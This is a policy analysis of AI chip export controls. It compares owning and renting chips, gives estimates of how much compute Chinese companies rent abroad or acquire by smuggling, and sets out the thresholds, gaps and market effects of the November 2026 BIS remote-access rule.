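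The work also needs different hardware. Weapons simulations mostly use 64-bit arithmetic, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, while AI can use 16 bits or fewer. El Capitan, the main weapons supercomputer at Livermore, uses AMD chips that can each do about 61 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Nvidia's B300 can do little more than one trillion, because most of its space is used for low-precision AI arithmetic. The laboratories also keep their machines busy day and night for years, and at that level of use, buying costs less than renting. A classified cloud with suitable chips could probably run some of these simulations, but the government would save little.

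### What an owner has that a renter lacks

Chinese companies that bought Nvidia's A100s before October 2022 could keep using them after the United States banned further sales. They could also sell the chips, whereas a renter has nothing to sell when the contract ends. An owner can remove monitoring software, change the cooling or connect the chips in an unusual way. But the owner's control is limited because Nvidia's chips accept only low-level software that Nvidia has signed.

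Possessing the chips also gives more secrecy than renting them, because no outside company keeps a record of the hours used or holds a copy of the data. But a data centre with 50,000 chips needs a power line and cooling equipment that show up on satellite pictures, and Gargiulo's results suggest that an inspector with access to the power supply could learn something about the work inside.

Keeping a machine on site does not make it safe from attack. The Stuxnet program damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2010, although the plant's control system had no internet connection. Insiders can also be careless or disloyal. In 2000 Los Alamos lost two hard drives with nuclear secrets from a vault and found them weeks later behind a photocopier. In a war zone, a missile can destroy the only copy of the data, which is why Ukraine sent Delta's servers abroad.

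Chips also break. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, GPU faults interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, the owner of 2,304 chips would have about 140 such faults a year. Many need only a restart, but some need a new part. An owner Nvidia is not allowed to supply has to keep spares, buy smuggled ones or let the cluster shrink, while a renter reports the fault and gets another machine.

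Software on an air-gapped machine gradually goes out of date. Nvidia regularly publishes updates that fix security holes and make new models run faster, but someone has to check each one and carry it in. The model also stays the same after installation, and Los Alamos has to ask OpenAI if it wants a newer one.

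## What cross-border rental and the 2026 US rule show

Companies have a reason to rent chips when they can't legally buy them, and to import chips when they lose access to rented ones. How readily they switch is evidence of how well renting and buying substitute for each other. Chinese companies provide the largest test because, until BIS limited renting abroad in November 2026, they could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy.

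### How much computing Chinese companies rent

No cloud company discloses how much of its capacity Chinese customers use, so every figure is an estimate. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, starts with clusters known from news reports and procurement documents and gives each a range of possible sizes. The range for INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta is narrow because the number of chips is public. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where ByteDance uses chips from the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk also allows for rentals in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and for undiscovered rentals. A program repeatedly picks a random value from each range and adds the values up. The median total is about a million H100-equivalents.

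The same article estimates the chips that Chinese companies have at home:

| Source of computing | Middle estimate, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

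By these figures, Chinese companies rent more than a third of their computing power, making rental their largest source. Counting in H100-equivalents somewhat overstates rental's share, because the unit measures only arithmetic speed. Legal imports include about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 may well be better than an H100 at inference.

The three best-documented rentals account for about an eighth of the million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates. ByteDance arranged to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company, Aolani, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. The order was worth more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani had previously run about $100 million worth of hardware. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan and INF Tech's 2,304 chips bring the total to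 about 53,000 chips, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk counts a B200 as 2.5 H100s. The rest of the estimate comes from the Johor cluster, less certain reports and an allowance for undiscovered rentals.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a lower and an upper bound on the amount China rents. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies with no cloud business, then the chips that American frontier laboratories use, which leaves about 9 million available to rent. This figure measures supply, so it is weak evidence of how much Chinese companies rent. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk used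 many of the same kinds of reports, so the rough agreement between 670,000 and a million is weaker support than two independent counts would be.

A third estimate covers where the rented chips are. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a December report from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group that Konstantin Pilz founded. The report estimates that data centres in the United States provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access. ByteDance accounts for most of that, and the report projects that it will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026. At 2.5 H100s each, that is 150,000 H100-equivalents. If that were the whole 13 per cent, Chinese companies would be renting about 1.15 million in all, which fits ChinaTalk's figure. But the report's range for ByteDance runs from 10,000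 to 200,000 chips, so the match could be luck. Some of those chips may also serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent, rather than Chinese AI development.

ChinaTalk checked its total with a second article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which infers the number of chips from how much computing Chinese AI services use. It estimates that inference requires 237,000 H100-equivalents running constantly. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so this takes about 431,000 installed chips, and training takes another 128,000. The article assumes that only 20 per cent of all Chinese AI chips are in service at a given moment, since others are in transit, newly installed or between jobs, which again gives a total of 2.8 million.

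The total depends heavily on that last assumption. It would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent. Having four-fifths of the chips out of service is also hard to reconcile with a shortage so severe that Moonshot put new subscribers on a waiting list. If 60 per cent were in service, the same workload would need fewer than a million chips. The second article therefore gives the first little support, and its author partly concedes this by suggesting that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

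ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of "latency requirements". If this refers to the distance between China and the data centre, it is mistaken, because a training run hardly uses that connection. The objection would hold for a run split across distant data centres, but some individual sites, such as ByteDance's in Malaysia, are large enough to train a frontier model.

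### Why anyone smuggles a chip they could rent

Chinese buyers have switched chips each time the rules changed. By ChinaTalk's count, they bought about 198,000 A100s before BIS restricted that chip in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips, and sold about 237,000 of them in a year. After BIS restricted those, Nvidia released the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed, and Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of them until April 2025.

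In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) slightly reopened the legal route by moving some exports to China to case-by-case review. King writes that H200 licences reportedly allow each customer at most 75,000 chips, while Blackwells remain barred. Until November 2026, a customer renting abroad could use as many Blackwells as it could find.

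Smuggling nevertheless grew while renting was legal. ChinaTalk estimates that 140,000 H100-equivalents entered China illegally in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025, an increase partly due to smugglers switching to faster chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 higher, at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

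These estimates change a lot with each new case. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 was 240,000, but it rose by 30 per cent after news broke of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. AIAIAI.FYI's summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has since traced more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips to China. If that figure includes cooling and other overheads, and the total is twice the chips' own power, it would supply about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 B200s. Both numbers are well above Epoch AI's middle estimate, though SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of an additional year.

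Trade statistics are more direct evidence but much narrower in scope. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. At $50,000 per H100 in a complete server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 64,000 H100s, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. If that estimate is right, most smuggled chips came by other routes or bypassed customs altogether. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, describes two other channels: purchases by universities and a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny.

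If renting were as good as having the chip in every way, hardly anyone would risk smuggling. Military bodies and companies on the Entity List have a reason to, because a cloud provider that checked its customers would turn them away. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggests that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are another reason. A bank in Shanghai may be unable to use a chip in Johor for its customers' records, however good the connection. Some companies may have wanted to rent but found nothing available, in which case their smuggling shows only that rented chips were scarce.

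Prices point the same way. On Tan's figures Tencent is paying $80,000 per chip in Japan, while the disputed contract for Moonshot's servers in Qingyang comes to $253,000 per chip:

| Deal | Chips | Total price | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, rented in Japan | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion | $80,000 |
| Moonshot, rented in western China (disputed) | 256 B300s | $64.8 million | $253,000 |
| Aolani's hardware for ByteDance in Malaysia | about 36,000 Blackwells | over $2.5 billion | over $69,000 |

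The threefold difference is only a rough guide, because the first two contracts may run for different lengths of time and a B300 is better than a B200. But Bloomberg also found a very large premium in its comparison with American rents. Tencent's price is about $3.04 per chip-hour over three years, or $1.83 over five, so Tencent was evidently not paying extra because it is Chinese. If anyone did pay three times as much in Qingyang, they needed the chips in China or could not get them elsewhere.

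In early November, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a markup of $2.8 million on restricted Nvidia hardware. That is far too much for one chip, so it must refer to at least a whole server. A markup that large explains why middlemen risk reselling B300s. It also shows that a legal rental market a few hours' flight away had not satisfied the demand for chips inside China.

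The two markets can also overlap in one company. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, appeared in 2023 after the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road set up an offshore business with Chinese state backing, according to Tom's Hardware. A New York Times investigation in October 2025 described suspicions that Megaspeed had smuggled restricted chips to China or let Chinese customers use them remotely. Bain Capital's data centre company later removed it as a tenant. Rogelberg puts the value of the chips in question at $7.5 billion or more. Smuggling the chips would have been a crime, while remote use was usually lawful, but the difference may have mattered little to a Chinese laboratory that wanted to train a model.

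### Shipment was an export and use was not

BIS settled the legal question before anyone rented out AI chips on a large scale. Its first opinion, in January 2009, came before Amazon rented out any GPUs. BIS held that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that no controlled item crosses the border, because the machine stays where it is and the customer receives only the results. It treated software on an American server the same way if foreign users could run it but not download it.

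A company in Shenzhen could therefore legally rent an H100 in Malaysia over the internet, even though shipping the chip to Shenzhen could break the law. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, but it had not become law by November, when BIS acted under its existing powers. If the bill has not passed both houses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

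Pressure on BIS had meanwhile grown. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August, after the release of Kimi K3, BIS began mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that followed, according to the press release from BIS (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, said they had never seen this happen before, in an interview for *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

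### What the November rule covers

The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, still controls chips rather than computing time. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or moves or resells it abroad, now needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is treated as Chinese.

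The control applies to the chip wherever it goes, so it covers companies that earlier rules could not. The French company in CSET's 2023 example needs American chips, so it could no longer avoid the restriction by keeping American staff out of the sale. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers also needs a licence before it switches them to Chinese customers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the fullest legal account, gives the definition of "significant" as more than 12 million points of total processing performance. This is the score described earlier for single chips, added up over all the chips in question. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million points with about 50,000 H100s, so an H100 has 15,800 points and the threshold is

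12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A B200 scores about 36,000, so 333 of them reach the limit. That is 42 servers with eight chips each. The known deals are all far above it:

| Rental | Approximate score, in millions | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 92 | 8 |
| Tencent in Japan | 540 | 45 |
| ByteDance and Aolani in Malaysia | 1,440 | 120 |

The threshold is also about 63 times lower than the 48,000-H100 cluster that Heim and Egan had in mind for customer checks in 2023, but it still allows some serious training. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s can do 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run in a little over four months. A company could fine-tune a large model or serve many thousands of users well within the limit.

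Customers might try to stay under the threshold by renting 300 chips in each of ten places. BIS partly anticipated this by adding up the chips in "linked" data centres, meaning ones whose networks share work as a single whole. Ten data centres with no such link would each have their own allowance. Like the twenty small clusters described earlier, they could run a large model well but would be poorly suited to training one, so the rule restricts training more than inference.

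It is less clear whose use counts towards the limit. Morrison Foerster writes of computing for "companies" with Chinese headquarters, which suggests adding all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, while Wiley writes of computing for "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately. Ten start-ups with 40 B200s each would put a data centre over the limit if their use were added together, but would not come close if each were counted separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and how use is added up. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

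The rule also adds licence requirements for shipping AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS named these countries for an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). Companies with American headquarters can still send chips to their own data centres there if the exporter reports it. This gives Amazon and Microsoft an advantage in Malaysia over local companies such as Aolani, but both still need a licence to give Chinese customers more than the threshold. Japan is not among the five, but Tencent's provider there faces the same limit on Chinese customers.

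A data centre that already served Chinese customers above the threshold has a 90-day grace period, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is strong for an operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips, but much weaker for one that has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also considers BIS's claims about the legal position of existing data centres open to challenge.

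The rule leaves several ways around it, some of them deliberate. It exempts commercial recommenders, the programs that choose which video or product a user sees next, and these are a large part of ByteDance's business. The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter or operator knows, so the problem of customer checks arises here too. The rule also formally removed an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting the parameters of AI models, so it adds no new barrier for a Chinese company that takes home a model it has trained abroad.

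Data centres in the United States are the largest gap. A chip that goes from Nvidia's supplier to a building in Virginia is never exported, so an export rule can't cover it. Only a law like the Remote Access Security Act, or a different use of BIS's powers over American companies, would cover the renting itself. The United States therefore limits a Chinese company more strictly when it rents chips in Malaysia than when it rents them in Virginia. This makes some sense for anyone who values the control that renting gives over the customer, as Heim and Egan did, since American authorities can most easily watch and cut off a customer in Virginia.

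### Changes before and after 19 November

Nvidia began tightening its sales months before the rule. In July it cut its list of approved Asian AI chip buyers by more than half and vetted buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan more closely (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list*). In early November it reportedly told data centre operators around the world to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of their business (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*). One person in the trade told Udinmwen that this would "definitely hurt business".

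For a large data centre, Nvidia's limit is much looser than the government's. If every chip brought in the same revenue, an operator with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's limit, but only 333 under the BIS rule without a licence. To meet Nvidia's limit, a company like Aolani, whose expansion served one Chinese customer, would have had to find about as much business from non-Chinese customers.

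A week before the rule took effect, three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The companies expected tighter limits because of the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Their rush is the best evidence in this episode that Chinese companies value rented chips highly. They would have had little reason to hurry if they had considered renting a poor second choice, or if they could easily have used smuggled or Chinese chips instead.

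After BIS announced the rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*). The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that by 26 November some cloud companies were refusing all rentals to Chinese customers. That goes further than the law, which allows rentals below the threshold and gives existing customers until February. A provider that can't be sure who owns its customers, or how BIS will add up their chips, may find it cheaper to refuse them all than to pay for legal advice.

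Customers or providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. At Tencent's price of $80,000 per chip, that would pay for about 157,000 chips, equivalent to some 390,000 H100s. This is more than a third of the total computing capacity that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent. Much of the affected capacity may not exist yet, and delayed deals can resume if BIS grants a licence.

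Predictions of where Chinese companies will go instead are mostly forecasts. SemiAnalysis thinks their laboratories may train models on chips inside China and run them on chips abroad. The threshold favours that division, because inference can use small, scattered rentals. Training, the heaviest work, would then depend on Chinese-made, imported and smuggled chips. Distance alone would favour the opposite, with training abroad and the chips that answer users kept near them. Rogelberg reports that SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese cloud companies to double the data centre space they lease abroad between 2026 and 2029, so the firm evidently doesn't expect the rule to end the business.

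Two and a half weeks of news is enough to show that companies reacted and roughly how fast, but not that they replaced rented chips with imported ones. Smugglers need time to find supplies, new contracts take months to negotiate, and most existing rentals can legally continue until 17 February. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December to arrive.

Even later figures will be hard to interpret, because BIS changed two things on the same day. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips and turn to the black market, the price of a smuggled B300 should rise. But the licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore also obstructs the smugglers' usual routes, which would raise the price even if no renter turned to the black market. Pilz expects smuggling networks to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Rents outside China might fall as Chinese customers leave, but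 Nvidia's halted shipments reduce supply in the same region. AI companies elsewhere are also short of chips and would probably rent any that became available.

Rentals inside the United States offer a cleaner comparison because the rule did not restrict them. If Chinese companies care mainly about computing power, many of those that lose chips in Southeast Asia should move their work to American data centres, where they can still legally rent the same Blackwells. If they don't, the most likely reasons are a shortage of available chips and a fear that the US government would monitor them or cut off their access. The Center for Technology and Statecraft's figure of 13 per cent describes a market that had barely begun to adjust, so it can serve as a baseline for later counts.

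Policy may change before the market settles. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers whether Washington will strictly enforce its controls on chips and computing or trade them away in negotiations with Beijing. It judges a middle path more likely than either. A Chinese company that expects Washington to trade the controls away could reasonably wait a few months to rent chips instead of paying a smuggler's price now.
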